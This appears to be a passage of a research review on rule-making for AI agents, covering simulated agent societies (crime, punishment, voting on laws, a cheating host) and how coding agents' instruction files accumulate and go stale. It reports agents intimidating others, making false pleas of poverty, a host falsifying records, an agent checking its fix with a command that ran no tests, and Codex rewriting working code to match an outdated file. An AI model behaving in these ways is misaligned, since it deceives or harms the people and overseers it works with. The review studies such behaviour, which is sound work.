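Punishment appears to have increased crime, but a single agent, Anchor, committed about 90% of the crimes. Anchor had an instruction in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. Crime fell among the other nine agents. They could not have learned much from experience, since agents filed only 11 reports in total across the runs where proof was certain. But their prompt included the warning that "a reported crime is always proven", which may have deterred them.

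In a third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of the crimes. The software accepted 92% of reports when it could check the record, compared with 42% when it couldn't, and there were fewer crimes with the record (118, compared with 154 without it). But punished agents typically offended again within one simulated hour, and offenders attacked the agents that had reported them.

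This doesn't show that punishment can't deter agents, because offenders still gained more than they could expect to lose. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an offender gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points if proof was certain and 34 if it wasn't. Neither satisfies Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition for deterrence. The penalty would have needed to be at least 240 points, and nobody has tested whether a penalty that large would have stopped Anchor.

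Blocking an action works even if nobody would report the agent and the agent doesn't care about penalties. But agents may find another way to do harm. In one run, the software allowed a limited number of intimidations, and when the agents had used them up, they started punching instead. Software that blocks particular actions also can't judge what a message means, so it would have let through the Claude agents' false pleas of poverty. The researchers were testing a blocking system they had designed themselves, although they registered their predictions in advance and reported every run.

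### Laws that run as programs

In *Emergence World*, agents could pass a rule that no mechanism carried out. Rehm (2026) solved this problem in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* by having agents write their laws as short computer programs. Groups of five agents fished a shared lake. When an agent proposed a law, the software tested it on a copy of the world and showed voters the result. If a majority approved, the program ran every round from then on. Laws could limit catches, move fish between accounts, or expel a member.

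Each agent needed seven fish a round, so the group needed 35. The fish left in the lake doubled every round, up to a limit of 100, so a group that started with a full lake could take 50 a round indefinitely. Nobody starved over twelve rounds in 21 of the 40 groups without laws and 30 of the 40 with them. The difference is promising, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and after correcting for that it could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21).

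In a harsher setting, the lake's limit gradually fell to 56, enough to feed only four agents. Without laws, no group avoided starvation, and with laws, only one of 40 did. The agents could see that a smaller group might survive. Laws that would immediately expel particular members made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. In the harsh setting, most of the expulsion laws would have removed at least two of the five members.

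Rehm then took one law from an earlier run and changed when it would expel someone. When the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the agent, 8% of voters approved, compared with 55% when it would happen in a later round and the preview named nobody. Most voters mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, so they hadn't overlooked it.

Agents were much readier to accept a harsh rule when they didn't yet know who would lose by it, which supports making rules before the cases arise. It is also a reason not to let the parties vote on the cases themselves. A court can rule without the loser's consent, but a group of five that must vote on who goes hungry may never decide. Agents in *SCARCE* did settle cases by ballot, but the loser usually only had to wait.

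Removing the vote did not solve the problem by itself. When one agent could enact laws alone, six of the 40 groups avoided starvation, which is not clearly better than the one that did so with voting. When groups started with a reserve of 100 fish, eleven avoided starvation, and nearly all of those did so by sharing out the reserve, with all five members still present.

### Law that starts from nothing

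In all these simulations, rules can be made without a dispute, but someone has to think of them first. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to common law by starting with no laws and using lawsuits to find where they were needed. Its simulated town had one company, which tried to maximise its profit, and three workers, who wanted better pay, shorter hours, safer conditions and more cash in hand. Everyone acted twice a month for four months.

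A worker with a grievance could sue the company. A judge, also a language model, decided whether the company had broken an existing law, and could penalize it only if it had. At set intervals, another model acting as legislator read the lawsuits, especially those where the judge had found no law to apply, and could add, change or remove laws.

At first the company ignored the lawsuits and the workers went on strike. In the second month the legislator began to fill gaps in the law, and the workers went back to court. The company then looked for something the law didn't yet forbid, and the workers sued over that.

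| Setting | Workers' welfare (average ± spread) |
|---|---|
| No law at all | 58.8 ± 11.8 |
| Law built up from lawsuits | 67.5 ± 7.2 |
| Three labour laws at the start, open to change | 74.7 ± 7.4 |
| The same, but suing costs money and time off work | 69.6 ± 9.5 |

The workers did better with law built up from lawsuits than with no law, and better still when they started with laws the researchers had written. But there were six runs of each setting, and these gaps are only about as large as the variation between runs of the same setting. The comparison also favours the designed laws, because they set minimum standards for wages, overtime and safety, and the welfare score counted wages, hours and safety. The researchers also knew in advance what would go wrong, because they had built the company to exploit its workers, an advantage that people writing rules for real agents would not have.

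As in common law, disputes determine which rules exist. Nobody plans the whole body of law, and the legislator may never learn of an abuse that no worker sues over. The law therefore depends on who can use the courts, as in Rubin's model. When Wang and colleagues made the system corrupt, so that it reversed 70% of the rulings and laws that favoured workers, the workers sued about half as often and the company about five times as often.

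The paper also argues that high costs deter workers from suing, but its counts don't support this. Workers filed 5.8 lawsuits per run when suing was expensive and 5.5 when it was free. They may have been worse off in the expensive runs simply because they paid to sue.

*Law in Silico* departs from common law mainly by having a separate legislator. A common-law judge who finds no rule still has to decide the case, and the decision can become a precedent. In the simulation, the first worker to complain of a new abuse gets nothing, and a past ruling affects later cases only if the legislator turns it into a law. This arrangement is closer to the English statute of 1285, which left the hard cases to Parliament.

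A separate legislator can compare several cases before it writes a rule, and can repeal a rule that turns out badly. It also meets Bentham's objection, because nobody is penalized under a law that didn't exist when they acted. But people have less reason to bring the first case if they can't win it, and the workers soon gave up on the courts for a while. The simulation leaves out distinguishing, so it can test whether a legislator learns from complaints, but not whether agents would refine a precedent well.

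### Few runs, invented stakes and a trusted host

Simulated societies can differ widely under identical rules. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' second study, the five runs with certain proof had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. Akkil and colleagues report one run per town, though they say repeated runs ended in broadly the same way. A single run can show that a group of agents can collapse or govern itself, but not how often it will.

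The stakes are also invented, since nobody goes hungry when a simulated lake is empty and a "punch" is only a command that lowers a number. Agents are very sensitive to how the researcher describes the game. When Rehm asked agents to vote on their own expulsion from a starving group, 91% agreed if the prompt mentioned a duty to the community, and 2.5% agreed if it instructed them to act in their own interest. The share of agents that obey a rule in a simulation is therefore a poor guide to how many would obey it in real work. Comparisons between rules are more useful, as long as the prompts are otherwise the same.

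Most of these simulations also have a single operator that runs the world, keeps the records and applies the rules, and the agents have to accept what it does. Real agents often work for different organisations that don't have to trust each other. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this situation in their last study by dividing the ten agents among three organisations and letting one of them run the town. The software was supposed to block all crimes, as before.

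There were no crimes when the host was honest, but when it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes over five runs and deleted them from the record. It rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of the false accusations it made against the other organisations' agents. The researchers then gave every organisation its own copy of the record and let an action go ahead only if the other organisations accepted it. After this change, the same cheating produced no crimes or false convictions.

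The researchers acknowledge that this result follows almost directly from the design, but they couldn't predict how the agents would react to a dishonest host. They expected the victims to stop complaining or to strike back, but the honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host upheld none. The agents could also have voted to expel members of the cheating organisation, but none proposed it.

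## How corrections become written rules for coding agents

Software teams already build up rules for their agents case by case, in projects where mistakes waste time and money. They usually keep the rules in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. Agents may propose or draft rules, but people usually decide which ones go in.

### From a mistake to a rule

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, Microsoft, 2026) describes a loop that ran for four weeks on a platform of more than 35 connected services. An agent writes code and goes through a checklist before submitting it. When a human reviewer finds a mistake that the agent missed, the engineer who receives the comment asks whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. If so, the engineer adds a general rule to the instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every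 later session.

For example, an agent set up a new internal web client without adding it to the list of clients that the security policy allowed. The resulting rule, R17, requires agents to add every new internal client to the list. It includes the reason, that an unlisted client would fail a security check when the program runs, and cites the review comment that prompted the rule. Anyone deciding whether R17 covers an odd case can therefore look up the original case, which a summarised memory like those in the AI Village might have lost.

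The file began with 5 behavioural rules and grew to 10 after one week, 16 after two and 18 after three. It stayed at 18 in the fourth week. Aggarwal and Ghalaty think growth slowed because the rules by then covered the most common mistakes. Human reviewers prompted only 7 of the 18 rules, automated review programs prompted 4, and failures in live services prompted 3. The paper lists the other 4 as self-discovered.

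Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and found that none recurred once the file contained a rule against it. They counted 74 "exposures" to these mistakes, where each session after a rule was added counts as one exposure for that kind of mistake. There were only 11 sessions, so one session could count as nine exposures. Only four sessions were mainly for writing code. In the others, such as incident investigations, the agent may have had no opportunity to make some of these mistakes.

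There was also no control group, so nobody knows how often the agents would have erred without the rules. If only 25 of the exposures gave an agent a real chance to repeat its mistake, the probability of a clean record by luck is about 7% if agents without the rules would have erred 10% of the time, and about 60% if they would have erred 2% of the time. The lower rate is plausible because a team that writes a rule after a single mistake may well be guarding against a rare one.

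### The conflict between Rule 1 and Rule 8

The team ran into one real conflict between rules. In its programming framework, some objects hold a resource, such as a network connection, that a program should release when it has finished with them. Rule 1 required agents to dispose of all such objects automatically. Rule 8 forbade them to dispose of one kind, web clients that came from a factory, which is a part of the framework that creates these clients and manages their lifetime. A reviewer had caught an agent disposing of one of these clients.

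The team noticed the conflict during a code review and narrowed Rule 1 so that it no longer covered those clients.

A common-law court could have reached much the same result by distinguishing a precedent. Rule 1 ignored a relevant fact, who manages the object's lifetime, and the exception added that fact while leaving the rule in place for everything else. But a court that distinguishes a precedent can't rewrite it, and later readers have to work out from both decisions when the precedent applies. The team edited Rule 1 itself, as a legislature amends a statute, so later agents didn't need to know that the two rules had ever conflicted.

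The human engineers acted as judges, using the same review process that they used for code. The agents neither argued the case nor voted on it. It was also an easy case, because nobody stood to lose from the answer and the question, as Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe it, was a factual one about which behaviour was correct in the framework. A dispute between two agents that need the same GPU would be harder, because no manual contains the answer. Aggarwal and Ghalaty leave open how several teams should resolve conflicts between their rules.

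### Lasting rules and one-off instructions

Before a correction can become a rule, a person or a model has to decide whether whoever made it meant it to last. Aggarwal and Ghalaty left this decision to the engineer, while *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives it to a language model. The system treats "be detailed this time" as an instruction for the current task, and "from now on, be more detailed" as a change to a lasting rule. It has to support each rule with the user's own words, and it creates no rule if it's unclear what the user wants or where the rule should apply.

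To test this, they took 24 kinds of behaviour that users had actually corrected and worded an instruction about each in eight ways. The model rejected all 48 one-off instructions, deferred all 24 whose scope was unclear, and accepted 113 of the 120 lasting ones. Its seven errors were less harmful than the opposite mistake, because a user can repeat a missed correction but may not notice that a one-off instruction has become permanent. The test was probably easier than real use, however, because the researchers had worded the instructions to signal the difference. A real user is more likely to complain that the agent has left debugging files behind again, and leave the model to infer the rule.

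The system keeps each exception attached to the rule it modifies, and a later correction can revise an existing rule instead of adding another. In a test on 16 real corrections, it chose the right kind of change 15 times, but it also picked the right rule to change in only 13 of those. It tended to make mistakes when several existing rules were similar.

An agent can also appeal once if an automatic check finds that its work breaks a rule. A separate language model call then evaluates the agent's evidence. If the appeal succeeds, the decision applies only to that piece of work, and the stored rule doesn't change. The system therefore accumulates rules from what users tell it but not precedents, because the next agent with the same objection has to make its own appeal.

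### What developers report and what they change

In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers and analysed 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects. In the survey, 78% gave correcting the AI's errors as a reason for changing their rules, and 48% reported adding rules when the AI made a mistake. But 72% also had an AI generate rules and then refined them, so many rules begin as a model's draft rather than as a correction.

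In the projects' histories, however, Cai and colleagues could identify the reason for 511 rule changes, and only 32 of these (6%) corrected an error. More than half extended the rules to new parts of a project or gave the agent more background. They could not tell why another 1,029 changes were made.

Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember frustrating errors better than routine updates. The two percentages also measure different things. A developer who makes one correction and fifteen other changes counts towards the 78%, but corrections are only 6% of that developer's changes. And about half the projects had a single contributor, so there was often no separate reviewer to correct the agent.

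When developers did correct an error, they added a new rule in 22 of the 32 cases and edited an existing one in only 7. The narrowing of Rule 1 may therefore be unusual.

The researchers also had a language model judge whether projects complied with 160 of the rules before and after developers added or changed them. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. Developers may have fixed the code by hand at the same time, so the new wording may not explain the whole increase. Compliance was highest, at 76%, in the commit (a saved set of changes) that updated the rule, and had fallen to about 65% four or five commits later.

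### Following rules without solving more tasks

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used automatically generated scripts to check 6,541 agent commits against the instruction files of 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed.

Even when agents follow the rules, they may not solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on real programming tasks with and without an instruction file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed tests. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 points on another. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically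 significant. But the generated files raised the cost per task by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents hadn't ignored the files. They used uv, a tool for installing software packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost.

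Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two agents 288 times under three conditions.

| Condition | Claude Code: tasks solved | Codex: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 53% | 59% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 56% | 57% |
| Notes to consult when needed | 56% | 53% |

Khatri found no measurable effect on correctness, but the study used only 17 tasks. Khatri estimates that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time.

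Khatri also examined tasks where an agent had nearly succeeded. One task required code that refreshed a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that only tried again after a failure. Khatri concluded that agents in such cases lacked programming skill rather than facts about the project that an instruction file could supply.

Rules can also improve work in ways that these tests don't measure. One of Aggarwal and Ghalaty's rules covers how to write log messages so that details stay searchable, but a program with badly written messages can still pass its tests. The developers of one project in Khatri's study warned in their file that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the whole suite less often and took about a quarter less time per task, but this comparison covered only five tasks.

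A rule that prevents failures may have too small an effect for such a study to detect. Suppose a rule stops a mistake that would occur in 2% of tasks, and the mistake makes a test fail a quarter of the time. The rule then raises the success rate by half a percentage point, and ten such rules raise it by five points. These results are therefore compatible with those of Aggarwal and Ghalaty, who asked only whether particular mistakes recurred. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Khatri distinguished between rules that grew out of corrections and other instructions.

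Zhou and colleagues ran a controlled test of rules learned from corrections. A language model played three users, who corrected an agent during 8 practice scenarios. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agent 16 new scenarios with no further corrections. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences, and its score on the task.

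| Model | Preferences broken: no rules | Rules as text | Rules with checks | Task score: no rules | Rules as text | Rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 54.6 | 34.7 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 58.7 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 86.3 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 72.9 |

The corrections clearly changed what the agents did, but the task scores hardly moved. The preferences concerned how each user liked the work done, while the scores measured whether the answers were right. In a separate experiment, simulated users gave feedback on how to solve coding tasks. The rules learned from that feedback raised the quality of first attempts at new tasks by just under two points for both models tested. The subject of a correction seems to matter as much as whether the agent remembers it.

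### Turning written rules into automatic checks

Agents obeyed the same rules more often with checks than with text alone. Zhou and colleagues found this again with 19 coding tasks drawn from one person's real work. Agents followed 32% of that person's preferences with no rules, 55% with the rules as text and 70% with checks. Without checks, agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it.

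*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) applied the idea to whole instruction files. A parser splits the file into separate rules, using its headings to track what each rule covers. A language model then rewrites each rule to make sense on its own, and a coding agent writes small programs to check the rules. Some block forbidden commands before they run. Others search the code for forbidden patterns or check that new files are in the right place. Each report of a breach names the rule, so the agent can correct its work. For rules that need judgement, such as one against interfering with another component's stored data, a language model reviews the work and can only issue a warning.

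Sharma tested the system on 300 programming tasks. With the instruction file alone, 67% of the agent's solutions followed every rule, compared with 88% when the checks were added. The share of tasks solved rose from 53% to 57%, a statistically significant net gain of 13 tasks. Extra rounds of feedback alone don't explain the improvement, because when a second language model criticised the work instead, only 50% of solutions followed every rule and the agent solved 52% of tasks.

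The compliance figures probably overstate how much the checks helped, because Sharma used the same programs to tell the agent what to fix and to measure compliance. The figures for tasks solved don't have this problem, since they come from the benchmark's own tests. But a language model extracted the rules from the projects' existing documentation and settings, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on rules that began as corrections.

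A vague rule also needs a fixed meaning before it can be enforced by a program, and ContextCov interprets such rules strictly. If a developer writes "Use pnpm" (a tool that installs packages), the system bans three rival tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Human annotators checked 384 breaches that the programs had reported in existing code and judged about 83% of the reports correct. Sharma argues that wrongly blocking an agent is useful because it prompts somebody to write a clearer rule, and that the agent could propose the new wording.

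A human reviewer can make an exception on the spot, but a faulty automated check keeps blocking good work until somebody changes it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is one developer's record of 118 agent failures and the guardrails added in response. It reports that one false alarm came back weeks later and that some fixes caused new failures.

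## Why accumulated rules are seldom repealed

Maintainers seldom delete a rule, even when they think it does more harm than good. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced individual instructions through the histories of public coding projects and found that maintainers kept adding them and rarely removed one. Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone who has just watched an agent fail can add a rule, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there, which people forget.

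### The chance that somebody deletes a rule

Suppose an instruction file tells agents to run the database tests one at a time, and nobody remembers why. A maintainer could delete the rule and see whether anything breaks. But another rule might be preventing the same failure, in which case the failure would return only if both were deleted. To be certain which rules are unnecessary, the maintainer would have to test every combination. Ten rules have 1,024 combinations, and 39 rules, the number in the median file that Chakrabarti studied, have about 550 billion. If someone had noted beside the rule that two tests once overwrote each other's data, the maintainer would only need to check whether they still could.

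Chakrabarti's model is built on the deletion hazard, which is the chance that a maintainer deletes a rule of a given age at the next revision of the file. In the model, this happens only if the maintainer can still recover the reason for the rule and finds that the project no longer needs it. If the chance of recovering the reason after *a* revisions is *e*^(−*ba*), the hazard is

*h*(*a*) = *s* × *e*^(−*ba*),

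where *b* is the rate of forgetting and *s* is the chance that the rule is unnecessary. In the real files, the best fit was 0.222 for *b* and 0.072 for *s*, so the hazard halves about every three revisions. It is 5.8% at the first revision after a rule enters the file, 3.0% at the fourth and 0.8% at the tenth. The chances shrink so quickly that they never add up to certainty. Maintainers eventually delete about a quarter of the rules, and the other 74.5% stay for good.

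The file therefore grows at a steady rate. If maintainers add ten rules at every revision, about 745 remain after 100 revisions and about 1,490 after 200. If rules of every age had a 3% chance of being deleted at each revision, the file would level off at about 333 rules, because maintainers would then be deleting as many rules as they added.

"For good" is an extrapolation from fairly short histories. If the hazard stopped falling at 0.5%, for example, the file would eventually level off too, at around 1,500 rules, and few real files have been revised enough times to distinguish the two cases. The 74.5% figure also excludes cases where somebody throws out most of the file at once, which is how most rules disappear.

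### Growth, rewriting and regrowth

Chakrabarti's data cover 1,867 public repositories and the lifetimes of 247,694 instructions. A program matched each instruction with its counterpart in the next version of the file, so a small change of wording didn't count as a deletion. The number of instructions in the average file grew by 226% over its history, while the instructions became only slightly longer. Of the repositories with more than one version of a file, 64% gained instructions and 27% lost them.

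Wholesale rewrites, revisions that removed at least 75% of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2% of all removals. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and nearly a third of rewrites left the file empty. Only 5% of the messages describing these rewrites said the file was too long, and none said it had stopped working.

After the rewrites, the files grew again. Chakrabarti could follow 52 of them for ten revisions before and ten after their first rewrite. The typical file had been growing by 2.8% per revision, lost 73% of its instructions in the rewrite, and then grew by 4.8% per revision. This growth was faster only relative to the smaller file. As a share of its size just before the rewrite, the typical file gained about 21% in the ten revisions before and about 12% in the ten after.

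Some of the rules that maintainers added were ones they had previously removed. Of these restored instructions, 60% had been lost in a rewrite. This suggests that rewrites remove some rules the project still needs, but not that they are more careless than ordinary deletions, since rewrites account for 67% of all removals.

### Other reasons why old rules survive

A falling deletion hazard doesn't prove that people have forgotten anything. Chakrabarti tested four other explanations.

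| Explanation | What it predicts | What Chakrabarti found |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules stop applying | Maintainers delete old rules more often | They delete them less often |
| The project moves on to other matters | The same, whoever wrote the rule | Authors are a third more likely than others to delete their own rules |
| Weak rules go early and sturdy ones remain | The hazard falls, but along a different curve | The forgetting curve fits better |
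| Maintainers delete a fixed number of rules, however long the file is | Longer files don't have more deletions | Doubling a file's length raises deletions by about 67% |

The finding about authors is the most direct evidence that rules persist because people forget what they were for, since a rule's author is the person most likely to remember. But people may also feel freer to delete their own rules than a colleague's.

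The evidence against the explanation that weak rules are removed early is less decisive than it first appears. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than assuming an average rate, the forgetting curve scored 0.82 and the rival curve scored below zero. But when Chakrabarti combined the repositories by another statistical method, the scores were 0.66 and 0.54. With the fitted values, both curves imply that files grow without limit. Which curve is right still matters for the remedy, because recording the reasons for rules will help only if people are forgetting them.

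Research on human organisations suggests another explanation, which Chakrabarti didn't test. James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou recorded when Stanford University adopted, revised and revoked its formal rules between 1891 and 1987, on subjects from student conduct to purchasing. According to Dobbin's 2001 review of their book, *The Dynamics of Rules*, new rules changed most often, and older ones became stable as people learned to use them or get round them. This can happen even when people remember a rule's purpose. Habit seems a less likely explanation for agents, which read the file afresh in every session, but programmers can get used to a rule and write code that relies on it.

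Stanford also created rules faster than it dropped them. But Vakkuri (2002), in *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, notes that the growth was not exponential and that removing old rules made room for new ones. The university created fewer rules when it already had many. Chakrabarti found no such slowdown in instruction files, where maintainers added slightly more rules to longer files. This may be because a university committee has to find time to debate a rule, while a programmer can add a line in seconds.

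Human organisations don't always leave old rules alone, either. *Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) discusses studies in which the chance of abolishing a rule rose with the time since its last change, while the chance of revising it fell. Schulz used a simulation to explore one explanation, that organisations tolerate an outdated rule until it is past repair and then drop it. *Standard Operating Procedures and Organizational Learning*, a study of a German bank's personnel rules, helps reconcile these findings with Chakrabarti's result. The longer a rule had existed in any version, the less likely the bank was to abolish it. Abolition was more likely the longer a rule had gone without revision, but changes in the bank and its surroundings explained this effect.

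Chakrabarti measures an instruction's age from its first appearance, so by that measure the findings for the bank and the coding projects agree. Maintainers of instruction files may also follow Schulz's pattern, tolerating outdated rules until they rewrite everything, but Chakrabarti's hazard estimates exclude rewrites.

Rules can be revised regularly when someone is responsible for revising them. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes a study of 183 rules from three US agencies, which found that the agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once. But revising a rule is not the same as repealing it, and *Mozart and the Red Queen* reports that US regulation grew over fifty years by virtually any measure.

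### Keeping the reason with the rule

Chakrabarti then ran an experiment to test whether recording reasons would stop the growth. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as using no commas. Chakrabarti hid the requirements, usually two or three per task. One agent, the maintainer, wrote rules for another agent, which did the task. The program checked two randomly chosen requirements and returned a vague complaint about any failure, such as that the response had the wrong number of sentences. In the next round, a new maintainer with no memory of the earlier ones could add or delete rules.

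In one version, maintainers attached a note to each rule with the failure that had prompted it, a guess at the hidden requirement, and what would prove the guess wrong. Later maintainers could read the notes, but the agent doing the task couldn't. The table compares the results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks with a reference list, which was taken from the benchmark's own instructions and averaged 2.2 rules.

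| What maintainers could read besides the rules | Average number of rules | Excess over the reference list | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic notes | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| The reason for each rule | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The reasons kept the lists short but didn't improve the work. Agents using the reference list met about 86% of the requirements, so many of the short lists must have contained the wrong rules. The tasks were also much simpler than a real project, with very few requirements, none of which changed.

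The form of the notes mattered a lot. In a shorter experiment, lists kept with free-prose notes ended up about as long as lists kept without notes. Using a more capable model as the maintainer wasn't enough to solve the problem. Without notes, Claude Opus 5 ended with lists nearly seven times as long as the reference, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 ended with lists 1.7 times as long. However, Opus 5 also gained the most from the notes.

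Instructions rarely include reasons. Only 0.9% of those in the repositories Chakrabarti studied contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Maintainers rewrote files containing at least one such phrase a third less often than other files of similar size and age, but this may be because teams that give reasons are more careful.

It may be possible to recover lost reasons from a project's history. Chakrabarti had one model read the histories of 11 projects and write a reason for each instruction, and had another prune the instruction files. The second model deleted 17% of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6% when it didn't. Chakrabarti then measured how well agents followed the instructions that the projects' maintainers had later chosen to keep. Agents followed 42% of them with the original files, 44% after the pruning with reasons, and 38% after the pruning without, so the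 main benefit of the reasons may have been to prevent bad deletions.

A judge's reasons also help later judges decide whether a precedent should still apply. Judges after *Winterbottom* could ask whether Lord Abinger's fear of too many lawsuits was justified and whether it applied to a jar of mislabelled poison. If the report had said only that the coach supplier won, they would have had much less to examine. Common lawyers have a maxim that a rule should cease when the reason for it does.

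But a judgment mainly defends its result. Judges seldom have to say what would prove them wrong, whereas Chakrabarti's maintainers did. Judges also write for the people who must obey the rule as well as for later judges. In Chakrabarti's experiment, showing the notes to the agent doing the task made the lists longer and didn't help it meet the requirements.

A mistaken reason can also lead someone to delete a rule the project needs. Chakrabarti therefore recommends that a person stay involved in deletions and that automatic pruning leave safety rules alone.

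Wholesale rewriting avoids the need to find out why any particular rule exists. It somewhat resembles codification, in which a legislature replaces scattered rules and precedents with a single text, but codifiers usually study the old law and restate much of it. Parliament likewise kept most of the judge-made law when it abolished the forms of action. In Chakrabarti's data, by contrast, only a third of the rewrites replaced even half of the text they removed.

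The maintainers of the 11 projects cut about three quarters of their instructions. Agents then followed the remaining ones 37.5% of the time, down from 42%. Some of the deleted instructions may have supported the ones that remained, which is a risk of deleting rules without knowing what they do.

### Testing whether a rule is still needed

If nobody knows the reason for a rule, a team can still try to reproduce the failure that led to it. Hassan Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, which records 118 agent failures in one personal repository. For each of five old failures, he made one copy of the repository from just before the fix and another with only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

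| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated totals in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined) |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a destructive command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
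| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | All declined | All declined |

Only one failure came back without its fix, but the other fixes may still be necessary. Two of them had no real test, because a written ban on the dash remained in both copies and no agent tried the destructive command. Only the rule about reversed decisions was really tested, and even an agent that made that mistake a third of the time would avoid it in all three runs 30% of the time. The original failures also involved different models, so the newer model may not be the only explanation.

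The method is more useful than these few results. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a team could afford to test many rules and repeat each test more often. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest it. Courts cannot test precedents this way, because nobody can rerun a dispute to see what people would have done without the precedent.

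Testing doesn't reduce the number of rules unless somebody deletes the ones that fail. The repository's rule text grew from 4,921 words to over 17,000 in 18 days. A limit on the length of the main file mostly moved rules into other files. A manual clean-up cut the total by 32%, but the text grew by 27% in the next three weeks.

The failure that did come back was a case of outdated documentation, the largest category in the record. That category accounted for 48 of the 118 failures, though 35 of them came from a single day of audits. A better model doesn't prevent this problem, because any change to the project can make a statement about it false.

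A model asked to look for outdated statements finds some but misses many. In a test with 47 known outdated statements, a single audit by Sonnet 5.5 found about half on average, and few of the problems it reported were false alarms. Together, nine audits by three models found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but just two of the five that an auditor could detect only from the project's history.

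### Agents that follow outdated files

Instruction files can go out of date without growing. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 74% of the AI configuration files had not changed since they were added. Even when people revise a file, they may leave its errors in place. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three instructions, all from active projects, that had become wrong when somebody moved part of the code. Maintainers had since edited the three files 2, 13 and 4 times without correcting those instructions.

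Mehtiyev and colleagues ran agents 732 times on bugs in these projects, with the outdated line in the file left alone, corrected or removed. Agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. They never used an outdated code location, because their tasks didn't require it. They fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions. With the outdated test command, Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected one. In 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, it first checked its repair using a command that ran no tests but appeared to succeed.

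In 133 runs, agents acted on an outdated line in the file, but they told the user about the error in only 21 of them. None edited the file or suggested correcting it, though nobody had asked them to. In Rubin's model, people who lose under a bad rule challenge it in court because they expect to keep losing. Here, the outdated line does a little harm in each session and then the session ends, so no agent has a reason to complain and the maintainer never learns the total harm.

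Deleting an outdated line wasn't always enough. Without any test command, Sonnet 5.5 needed as many tool calls as it did with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. After Mehtiyev and colleagues removed the outdated procedure, agents also guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. Correcting the line prevented both problems, but somebody has to know what the line should say.

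An outdated rule that refers to a missing folder produces an error, but agents can follow an outdated rule about how to write code without meeting any obstacle. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the working code used another, then asked agents to add a feature. The agents followed the file in 90% of their choices.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually still followed the file. OpenAI's Codex changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the code no longer passed the project's original tests. Xu and Wu think this happens because the agent's software presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent.

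In a single sentence, Xu and Wu told agents to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report every disagreement. This instruction raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4% to 91%, and no agent rewrote working code. Some legal systems have a comparable doctrine called desuetude, under which a law can lapse after long disuse.

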